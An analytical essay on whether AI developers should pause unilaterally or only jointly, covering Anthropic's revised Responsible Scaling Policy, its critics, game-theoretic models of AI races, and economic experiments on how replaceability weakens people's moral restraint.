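Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, led the rewriting of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and had pushed for it for about a year, so he is defending his own work and his employer's policy. In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he accepts that many people thought Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. But he thinks such a promise was never a good idea.

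One of Karnofsky's reasons is that he expects Anthropic's staff to find it easier to write candid reports when a worrying conclusion no longer forces the company to stop. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had passed the next dangerous level, it might have had to stop for a long time, so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that the model had not passed it. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself, though he does not think they made unreasonable judgements.

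He also argues that a lone pause would probably fail as a warning. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped while the evidence was this unclear would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He suggests that a proposal for everyone to stop is most believable when it comes from the company in the lead.

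This is partly a disagreement about numbers that nobody has. Suppose a joint stop would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, while one company stopping alone would raise it by 0.2 points because a careless rival would take its place. Stopping alone is worthwhile only if it makes a joint stop at least 4 percentage points more likely, since 4 per cent of 5 points is 0.2. Karnofsky thinks a lone pause in the conditions of February 2026 would have made regulation less likely, but those conditions have changed. After September, a company that paused would have been acting on something its main American rivals had also said they wanted.

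Karnofsky says the race doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better by cooperating, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a lone pause as an opportunity. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also gain by exploiting someone who cooperates alone. The more important question is whether those companies would refuse a pause that bound everyone. If they would, voluntary agreement won't be enough, and the duty to work for a joint exit becomes mainly a duty to work for laws.

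He thinks stopping alone could become the right choice, and for reasons beyond its consequences, but he has little confidence that anyone could write down the right conditions in advance.

### The case against it

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research centre GovAI, agree that the collective action problem is real. They point out that Anthropic's promises were already conditional under the old policy, which began with strong safeguards but included an exception allowing the company to lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. Under the new policy, they add, Anthropic begins with weaker commitments and will add to them if rivals add to theirs or if it has a clear lead. The change matters when the evidence about rivals is unclear, because the old starting point then favoured caution.

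Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and might have led others to act. Admitting in a report that the risk is too high will not have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund worry that some will weaken their promises without adding the new reports. They still came to see the change more favourably than they had at first, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have kept the old promise and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break.

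Mowshowitz is less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on in making important decisions. Someone who joined the company because it had promised to pause has a complaint even if the new policy is better, since a good reason for abandoning a promise doesn't cancel the obligation to people who relied on it. The footnote weakens the complaint, though not much if employees and outsiders had good reason to think the promise was firm. Anthropic did at least announce the change before the old promise would have forced it to stop.

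In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the new policy a plan of action, not a set of commitments. He says that Anthropic should try very hard to do at least what it thinks every developer should have to do. This resembles Hourdequin's view that people who ask for a common rule should also live by it. Anthropic can answer that one company cannot follow some parts of the rule alone, or that doing so would give the lead to someone worse. That answer does not cover measures the company could easily take. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised to assign a minimum number of staff to its safety goals, or to hold a board vote before releasing very capable models.

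### Promises that depend on other people

A *conditional commitment* is a promise to stop or slow down if named others do the same. It suits someone who would take part in a joint stop but thinks that stopping alone would be pointless or harmful. In the invented company of 1,000 engineers, each refusal achieved much more once the company ran out of replacements. An engineer there could sign a pledge that committed her to refuse only if 499 colleagues signed it too. If somebody outside the company kept the list secret until it was full, she would risk her job only if enough others had signed.

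Conditional promises to stop may never take effect. If OpenAI promises to stop once Anthropic has stopped, and Anthropic promises to stop once OpenAI has, both can keep their promises without ever stopping. They need a date on which both will stop, or somebody to announce that the conditions have been met.

The number of others who must join also matters. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never come into force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and several have not. Anthropic's second commitment has a similar weakness, since it depends on every relevant competitor. A promise that took effect once most of the leading developers had joined would be easier to trigger, but it would have to allow for what the rest might do.

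One party can begin a joint stop by taking a limited step on its own. In June 1963, President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. They had been negotiating for years, so his promise may not have been decisive, but he gave up little by making it and could have withdrawn it. An AI company could similarly delay a training run for three months and promise to wait three more if certain rivals delayed theirs.

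### A real search for agreement or an excuse?

It is easy to say "We will stop if everyone does" when nobody expects everyone to stop. Anyone who says it sincerely should tell the others exactly which developers must join, what each must stop doing, what evidence will count and when the promise will lapse. Anthropic's appendix describes the general situations but names no competitors and sets no standard for the evidence. Karnofsky has a private document on the circumstances in which a lone pause might be right. Publishing it as a statement of his present views would not bind Anthropic, but it would help outsiders judge later whether those circumstances had arisen.

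A company that makes a conditional promise should also give something up before the others agree. Until the conditions are met, the promise requires nothing of the company, so one that is counting on them not to be met can make it as easily as one that hopes they will be. Giving up sales of a finished model is better evidence of sincerity, though delaying a model that wasn't ready is hardly any evidence. By this standard, one of Anthropic's other commitments is weak evidence. The company will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if this costs no more than it cost the competitor, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

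People outside Anthropic need to be able to check its claims, especially the claim that its rivals are too dangerous to be allowed to lead. Anthropic still does much of the checking itself. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of its safety goals in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. That may be a real achievement, but the company set the goal and judged the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of one of the company's risk assessments, which is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

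The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic consults about the policy, has also been able to request one. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because rivals are dangerous too, it must publish its comparison with them, and both its board and the trust must approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use that excuse without the public knowing, but they don't let anyone outside the company reject it.

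Finally, a company that says only a joint stop would work must not obstruct one. It may oppose a badly written law, but it should then propose another that would bind it just as tightly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, first proposed policies of this kind in 2023 with Karnofsky's help. It suggested that a company should continue past its own limits only after exhausting the alternatives, including intensive campaigning for regulation, and should also tell its staff, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks that wording was too strong, because a company may never have clear enough evidence to say its work is no longer safe.

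Campaigning does not require that evidence, however. Williams and Freund argued in March that if regulation is the only solution to the problem Anthropic describes, the company should be doing more to get it. Public statements matter as well as lobbying, because a chief executive who tells governments that a joint slowdown is impossible makes them less likely to attempt one. Amodei came close to saying in January that it was impossible. The legislation he outlined in November, which included speed limits on automated AI research, is much better evidence that Anthropic wants a common rule. The evidence will be stronger still if the company supports a bill containing those limits.

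## What models of races show about stopping alone and stopping together

Anthropic's case against stopping alone rests on a guess about what its rivals would do next. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when such a guess should change a developer's decision.

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to hold back or race. In each box of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

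| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by racing than by holding back, and the same is true for B. So both race, and each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and its payoffs are ranked in the same order as in the usual argument for racing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise. A promise from B to hold back wouldn't solve the problem, because A does best by racing while B keeps that promise.

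The second game differs only in that holding back together is now better than racing alone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by doing whatever B does. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A can expect 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is more than one half. In the first game, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*p* for holding back and 2 + 2*p* for racing, so A should race whatever *p* is.

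Game theorists call the second game a *trust dilemma* or a stag hunt. "Stag hunt", the older name, comes from a story by Rousseau that *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies to states. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each would rather have stag than rabbit. But if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry, so a hunter who doubts that the others will stay may leave first. If he voices his doubts, he gives the others a reason to leave too.

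### What decides which game it is

The two tables differ in whether a developer prefers racing alone to having nobody race. Suppose that A values a safe victory at 10, shared restraint at 7 and losing control of its AI at −20. If the chance of losing control is *q*, racing alone is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, which is less than 7 once *q* is above 10 per cent. That threshold falls to 5 per cent if losing control is worth −50, and to about 4 per cent if losing control is still worth −20 but a safe victory is worth only 8. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about which game they are in, because one of them values winning more.

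The choice to race also depends on what each side believes about the danger. If A thinks the danger is high and B thinks it is low, A may be in a trust dilemma while B is in a prisoner's dilemma. B will then race, and A's best reply is to race too. Karnofsky expects some companies to treat a lone pause as an opportunity, and they would be rivals like B.

Some people also overlook the possibility that neither side will build. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about building a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, and it favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither would, and Jervis says this strongly biased the analysis. Anyone who assumes that others will build powerful AI whatever happens leaves out the same option.

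### The case for a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states racing to superintelligence are in a trust dilemma. Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these beliefs are right, a race is extremely dangerous even for the winner.

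Katzke and Futerman conclude that both the United States and China would prefer that nobody built an AI system that could defeat any army. A nuclear-armed rival might attack the leader's data centres before the system was finished. If the rival could steal the research instead, the leader would have no decisive advantage. The system would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow the democracy it was supposed to protect.

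Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a table in which shared restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race is worth 1. On the reading that fits their argument, racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine. They therefore think that even inspections that are far from perfect could work, especially as the huge data centres needed for such a project would be hard to hide. They do not expect arms control to work for AI in general, because military and civilian systems are so alike. They also accept that a project would be easier to hide if developers could spread the training over many sites.

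The figure of one in nine applies only if holding back alone is hardly worse than a race. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption of a decisive advantage, since a state that held back alone could find itself at the winner's mercy. If that outcome were worth −71 instead of 0, a state would have to be 90 per cent sure that its rival would hold back too, and the inspections would have to be very good. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race is almost as bad as defeat, because it may end in war or loss of control. A state would then have little to lose by holding back and would need less trust in its rival. Their conclusion about inspections therefore depends on governments fearing the race itself nearly as much as losing it.

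A model published by RAND supports the more general point that shared dangers can change the incentives in a race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control to the model and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### Racing where speed does not pay

Katja Grace, who has surveyed hundreds of AI researchers about the risks of their work, argued in Time in 2023 that the comparison with an arms race is misleading. One side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so even a developer who cares only about their own interests can end up worse off by rushing. She compares the developers to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but one of them sprints because he fears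 that another person might, and thinks he can do it more carefully.

Whether a party benefits from sprinting depends on facts that people take for granted when they call a situation an "arms race". Grace lists how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one party's precautions protect everyone, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. The answer also depends on how much the danger grows when another party speeds up, and on how the others respond.

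*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that speed may not be in the companies' interest, even though they say they are racing and behave as if they were. Chess champions who play chess at an event where all the prizes are for draughts are using the wrong strategy, and their playing doesn't make the event a chess tournament. Grace imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. If they contain soldiers, a city gains nothing by being first.

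Grace's distinction matters because people use the race to justify endangering others and to dismiss attempts at agreement. Both assume that the other side's interests commit it to racing. If it is only mistaken, it might be persuaded to stop, but until then it will build just as fast as a rival with good reasons. A developer in a trust dilemma would still have to race against it. But a developer in the position of a city that expects the horse to contain soldiers should not build, whatever its rivals do.

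### How teams trade safety for speed

The payoff tables allow only two choices, but a developer can also race with more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice.

In one model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A weak team can win by neglecting safety when µ is small, but capability matters more when µ is large.

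A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value of a rival's success depends on *enmity*, which runs from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If there are *n* equally careful teams, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety level *s* times the enmity *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The expected loss, from the added risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, is ε/*n*. Each team cuts its safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = µ/(*en*). If this is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution.

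Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. With ten teams instead of five, each has half the chance of winning, so it has half as much to lose by being careless and chooses half the level of safety.

The authors also consider teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 means a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 lets the team be completely safe. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the authors' formulas.

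| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information about capability tends to make the race more dangerous. Teams with no such information all choose the same moderate level of safety. But a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts corners to stay in front. If capability matters little and enmity is low, however, it can be safer for everyone's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own. And if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely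 to win.

This is a problem for people who want developers to publish more about their progress. Outsiders need that information to check a joint slowdown, but in this model it makes an uncontrolled race more dangerous. The model leaves out the possibility of agreement, so it can't show whether the danger outweighs the benefit. The authors suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, which would reduce enmity or the number of teams. The argument from defence works against this when its supporters describe a rival's victory as the end of freedom, because that description expresses very high enmity.

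### When a pause pays for a state

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with full enmity considers a disaster no worse than a rival's victory. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow a disaster to be much worse than defeat, even for the most bitter rivals. Most of these researchers are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it will be safe. Dung is also a co-author. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

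In their model, two states either pause or race. A race carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, an estimate that the authors base on surveys of AI researchers. Four other quantities determine what the states do:

- The *capability gap* is how far the front-runner is ahead.
- The *winner's advantage* runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
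- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence* measures how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. A cost of 2 means twice as bad.
- *Technological uncertainty* is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. More of it makes the result depend less on who is ahead.

Different combinations lead to four outcomes, which the paper calls worlds. The examples in the table follow from the paper's formulas when the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low.

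| World | What the two states do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Level states, cost of 1 |
| Trust | Both pause if each trusts the other, and otherwise both race | Level states, cost of 2 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Level states, cost of 10 |
| Subversion | The front-runner pauses and the laggard races | One state clearly ahead, cost of 2 |

Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, and Trust is the trust dilemma. For evenly matched states, Trust begins at a cost of about 1.6 and Safe Harmony at about 8.9. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, these thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the advantage stays at 1 but technological uncertainty doubles, they drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that isn't sure it can win has less reason to gamble.

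Someone considering a unilateral exit should worry most about the Subversion world. At a cost of 2, evenly matched states could both pause if they trusted each other. But if one state's lead is a third larger than the advantage a state gains by racing while the other pauses, the leader should pause and the laggard should race, whatever the other does. Pausing can still be in the leader's own interest, since it will probably win anyway and its victory will be safe, but it won't persuade the laggard to pause too.

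Roussel and colleagues accept that there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present, but think that room is growing because people increasingly fear losing control. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. This is good evidence of concern, but weaker evidence that governments now think the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the gains from winning. The United States published its AI Action Plan after the letter and the declaration, and the plan's goal was still dominance.

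Two of the model's assumptions also favour a moratorium. First, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its AI is perfectly safe, which may be too much to expect from any pause. Second, each state chooses only once whether to pause, though in practice a state can pause and later start racing again.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion, that the players race however large the catastrophe would be, because coming second destroys the value of waiting. For example, if B is certain to release a system as dangerous as A's, A faces the same disaster whether or not it races, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision. In the Leuven model the size of the disaster matters, because a state that pauses still has some chance of finishing first with a safe system.

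### Can rivals tell defence from attack?

The argument from defence also depends on the kind of technology the parties are building. Jervis asks whether a state's rivals can tell its defensive weapons from offensive ones, and whether attack or defence has the advantage. Defence has the advantage when it is easier to hold territory than to take it, or when a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack by spending less than a dollar on defence.

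| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can't tell defence from attack** | Most dangerous, because peaceful states act like aggressors | States alarm each other, but can often all be fairly secure |
| **Rivals can tell them apart** | States can arm without alarming others, but an aggressor may succeed | Safest |

Jervis illustrates the first question with nuclear missiles. A country could use land-based missiles to retaliate against cities or to destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so a rival could not judge its intentions from the weapons it bought. It could also use missiles on submarines to retaliate, but these were of little use against other submarines. Each side could therefore build as many submarine missiles as it wanted without threatening the other's ability to strike back.

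A frontier model that finds security flaws is like a land-based missile because it can serve both attack and defence. The repairs made with it are more like missiles on submarines, because they mainly serve defence. They may also make the rival safer, if it uses the same software. A company that wants others to believe its work is defensive should therefore publish repairs widely and quickly.

The balance between attack and defence probably differs between fields. Repairs can protect software for a long time, while Amodei expects attackers to have the advantage in biology. Governments' beliefs about the balance also matter, even when they are wrong. In 1914, European leaders hurried to strike first because they thought attack had the advantage, but trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured defenders. Jervis thinks that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their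 own trenches instead.

The argument from defence is weakest when either defence or attack has a large advantage. If defence does, a state can be safe with much smaller forces than its rival's, so a model some way behind the frontier may protect people well enough. If attack does, even the best model may protect its owner only by threatening the rival or striking first, which gives the rival reason to do the same. The argument is most convincing between these extremes, where defenders can hold out but only with AI about as good as the attacker's, as Amodei believes is the case in cyberdefence.

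### What the models cannot settle

The payoffs in all these models are assumed rather than measured. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, only developers who ignore safety can suffer the disaster and lose what they have gained. That assumption may be reasonable for a product that fails and ruins its maker, but not for an AI that escapes everyone's control. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay, has sliders that let readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom. This is a fair way to present the dispute, though two readers who enter different estimates can get opposite answers without either making a mistake.

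Even with the right payoffs, a model of this kind can show only what would serve the players. A company's researchers and investors may care a great deal whether Meta beats Microsoft, but as Grace points out, it may hardly matter to most other people. A company's best move in the model could still be wrong, because it endangers people whose interests are not included in the payoffs.

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how far the two can diverge. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of the system, threatening human survival. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction will build the system, because 10 per cent is less than 20.

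Someone who cares most about human survival, however, would want the American government to hold back. If China's project would also have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, holding back would reduce the risk of that disaster from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Even if China's project were four times as dangerous as the American one, holding back would still reduce the risk to 8 per cent. The American government would be acting rationally by building, but it would be asking everyone else to accept a greater danger so that it could avoid defeat.

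## Experiments and surveys on replaceable and shared wrongdoing

The players in a game-theoretic model do whatever serves them best, but real people might refuse to cause harm even when their refusal achieves nothing. Economists have tested this by paying people to cause a small but real harm and varying whether somebody else could cause it in their place. The results show how people behave and what they consider acceptable, but can't show whether "someone else would do it" is a good reason to cause harm.

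### The price of a mouse

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) had people choose between money and the life of a mouse. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 124 people decided alone after watching a video of how the mouse would die, and 46 per cent accepted its death for €10 or less. Another 72 people bargained in pairs. If the buyer and seller agreed on a price, they divided €20 and the mouse died; otherwise, neither got money and the mouse lived. Of the sellers, 72 per cent were willing to give up the mouse.

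People were also much more willing to let a mouse die in a larger market than when they decided alone, and the price of a mouse's life fell steeply. Falk and Szech found only small differences of this kind when the goods for sale were morally neutral.

This is weak evidence about replaceability, because either member of a pair could save the mouse by refusing to trade. The cause of the result is also disputed, because the traders had several rounds to make a deal, while people deciding alone chose only once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main result, but after adding further comparisons they concluded that repetition, rather than trading, had weakened people's scruples.

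In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman gave people deciding alone and people trading in a market the same number of chances to cancel a donation. In their Amsterdam markets, every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. In the first round, 49 per cent of the people deciding alone and 62 per cent of the traders cancelled a donation for €1.50 or less. Over four rounds, 59 per cent of those deciding alone and 89 per cent of the traders did so at least once. So repetition does matter, but it didn't explain the whole difference between the groups in this experiment.

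### When nobody's choice is decisive

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested replaceability more directly. Their 252 subjects were mostly students in Bonn. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and let one mouse die. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others had chosen. Each group member could also take €10, but if even one did, eight mice died.

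When people decided alone, 46.0 per cent took the money. In groups, 58.6 per cent did, although a member whose choice turned out to be decisive would kill eight mice instead of one. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if groups had no effect, so the evidence isn't overwhelming. The effect on the mice was much larger. Just under half died when people decided alone, and all died when people decided in groups. The 124 people who decided alone appear to be the same people as in the earlier market study, so the two experiments are not fully independent.

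A simple calculation shows why someone who cares about mice might take the money. Suppose the deaths of the eight mice would feel to her like a loss of *c* euros, and she thinks the other seven people will all refuse with probability *p*. If she takes the money, her payoff is 10 − *c*. If she refuses, the mice still die with probability 1 − *p*, so her expected payoff is −(1 − *p*)*c*. Taking the money is at least as good for her whenever *c* is no more than 10/*p*.

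For someone who decides alone, *p* is 1, so she takes the money only if the deaths matter to her no more than €10 does. If *p* is one half, the limit rises to €20. If each of the other seven has a 54 per cent chance of refusing, the rate at which people refused when deciding alone about one mouse, *p* is 0.54⁷, or about 1.3 per cent, and the limit is nearly €750. A person who would have paid €700 to save the mice will therefore take €10 to let them die. As more people reason this way, *p* falls further, which gives the next person a better excuse for taking the money.

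The subjects' own estimates fit this explanation. Those who thought it less likely that everyone else would refuse took the money more often. Falk and colleagues used these estimates to calculate that the subjects valued the lives of eight mice at about €71 on average, and that only about 9 per cent would have killed all eight for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. These figures depend on assumptions about how people's concern for mice varies, but they suggest a severe collective action problem, in which most of the subjects helped to bring about a result that they thought was not worth the money.

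In Bonn, about 18 per cent of those who were certain that their choice would make no difference still turned down the €10. This minority chose as Williams's George would have, though a few of them may have refused by mistake.

The rule that one person is enough to cause the harm resembles one part of the AI race, because if a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe, the others' caution may not prevent it. The rule is a weaker match for the pace of development, since each developer that slows down may slow the field a little even if the others carry on. An engineer who applies the Bonn subjects' reasoning to the pace of AI may therefore be using an excuse that doesn't fit her case.

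### Does it help to go first?

The same researchers repeated the experiment with 481 people and a different harm. Each person could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 if everybody gave up the money, and nothing if anyone kept it. Some groups decided simultaneously, while in others people decided one after another and could see the earlier choices. After learning whether their group had lost the donation, everyone in the groups played an unexpected second round. The table gives the share who kept the money.

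| How people decided | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.7% | Less than 1 point higher |
| In groups, simultaneously | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| In groups, one after another | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| First person in each of these sequences | 43.3% | 76.7% |

Experience made people in groups behave worse but hardly changed the behaviour of people who decided alone. Group members had seen that their sacrifice was useless, whereas people who decided alone always knew their money would reach the charity.

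The people who went first are the most relevant to anyone considering a unilateral exit. In the first round they were about as generous as people deciding alone, and 17 of the 30 gave up their €10. Only two of those 17 groups (12 per cent) went on to make the donation. On average, the people who went first had estimated a 31 per cent chance that everyone else in their group would give. Falk and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been too optimistic about setting a good example. Most of them stopped trying after they saw what happened.

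This gives some support to Karnofsky's doubt that rivals would follow a company that paused alone. But unlike a leading AI developer, the people in the experiment could not talk to each other, explain themselves, make their sacrifice conditional on anyone else's or ask for a law.

Once anyone had kept the money, about 95 per cent of those who decided later kept it as well, since the donation was already lost. In the second round, however, people were much less likely to keep the money if nobody had yet done so and only a few people were left to decide. They had good reason to think their own sacrifice would make a difference. A conditional commitment is meant to put every party in that position.

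People in these groups were too hopeful about each other. When everyone in a group decided simultaneously, the chance that seven others would all give was about 0.2 per cent, judging by how many people gave, but almost everyone guessed higher. They may not have seen how quickly the chance shrinks when seven probabilities are multiplied. Whatever the cause, the mistake made people more generous than they would have been with accurate information about the others. Persuading AI engineers that their colleagues will never refuse may therefore make refusals rarer, even if the claim is true.

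### Knowing that it is wrong

*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper, reported that when there was a social norm against the selfish choice, subjects did not use the excuse that somebody else would act if they didn't. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to be selfish when another person could take their place. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) write only that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the excuse.

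The Amsterdam experiment suggests the opposite. Each market had five buyers and five sellers, who could make up to 15 trades between them. The first trades were worth more to the traders than the vaccines they cancelled, but the last few gave a buyer and a seller only 20 cents to share. In one version, each person could make at most three trades, so anyone who held back reduced the number of trades possible. In another, each person could make all 15, so others could make any trades that one person declined.

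The share of people who tried to make these nearly worthless trades rose from 32 per cent when others could not replace them to 83 per cent when others could. Yet people in the different markets judged the trades to be about equally inappropriate. Across all the sessions, 841 of 1,022 participants said it was socially inappropriate for someone deciding alone to take €1 instead of giving €1.50 to the vaccine fund. Being replaceable had not led the traders to think that cancelling vaccines was acceptable, and they did it even though they thought other people would disapprove.

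To test whether a few unscrupulous people had made most of the trades, Ziegler and colleagues set up further markets containing only people with a moderate concern for the vaccines. These people traded just as much. The researchers also told some traders about an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 people had tried to make a certain trade, and told others about a session in which nobody had. The first group then tried to trade more often than the second. This is good evidence that beliefs about other people cause the behaviour, and that people don't just adopt them afterwards to defend it.

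Replaceability probably influences people more when they compete for profit and can see that someone else will take any opportunity they leave. AI companies work under these conditions. The senior figures who endorsed a slower pace in September may have meant it, but the traders in Amsterdam show that people can sincerely disapprove of something and keep doing it because their competitors will.

The Amsterdam results also suggest a remedy. Traders in both versions faced the same prices and could do the same total harm, but most avoided the worst trades when each person could trade only a limited amount. A cap on each AI developer's computing power might have a similar effect, because rivals could not expand to fill the gap left by a developer that slowed down. However, the experimenters imposed the limits, so the traders did not have to agree on them.

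### How much one sentence can do

In *Excuse My Behavior*, a preliminary draft, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tested the excuse outside the laboratory by surveying 2,369 people in Germany in January and February 2025. In one question, people chose between travelling from Munich to Paris by plane, which cost €85 and produced 180 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and by train, which cost €110 and produced 24 kilograms. The survey stated that both journeys took the same time. Other questions offered similar choices between apples from New Zealand and Germany, and between ordinary and organic cotton T-shirts.

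The journeys were imaginary, but the researchers picked a fifth of the participants at random and gave one of each person's choices real consequences. If the choice was the flight, that person received €25, the difference in price. If it was the train, the researchers paid a charity to cut emissions by 156 kilograms.

Some participants also read that the flight would take place anyway and that if they didn't take it, someone else might. They chose the flight 5.5 percentage points more often than participants who read nothing extra. The same kind of sentence raised the share choosing the ordinary T-shirt by 5.4 points, though that result is less certain, and had no clear effect on the choice of apples. Participants who read only neutral facts about the journey, such as that tickets were still available, behaved much like those who read nothing extra.

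These effects are small compared with the one in Amsterdam, but the excuse here was a single sentence about what someone else *might* do, while the traders in Amsterdam could see that others were able to replace them.

Telling people instead that the seat might remain empty if they didn't take the flight had about twice the effect. It raised the share choosing the flight by 12.1 points, and the cheaper T-shirt and the imported apples also became more popular. An AI company that has already paid for a data centre could similarly think it wasteful not to train the next model. Danzer and Holzmann point out that both excuses ignore the longer run, in which lower demand can reduce the harm. An airline that keeps flying with empty seats will eventually schedule fewer flights, and investors who see idle data centres will build fewer of them.

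The survey also asked what people thought others would approve of, and the answers did not closely match people's choices. The sentence about replacement made people more likely to choose the flight without clearly making flying seem more acceptable. It made choosing the apples seem more acceptable, but people were not clearly more likely to choose them. This is another reason to doubt that disapproval alone will keep people from using the excuse.

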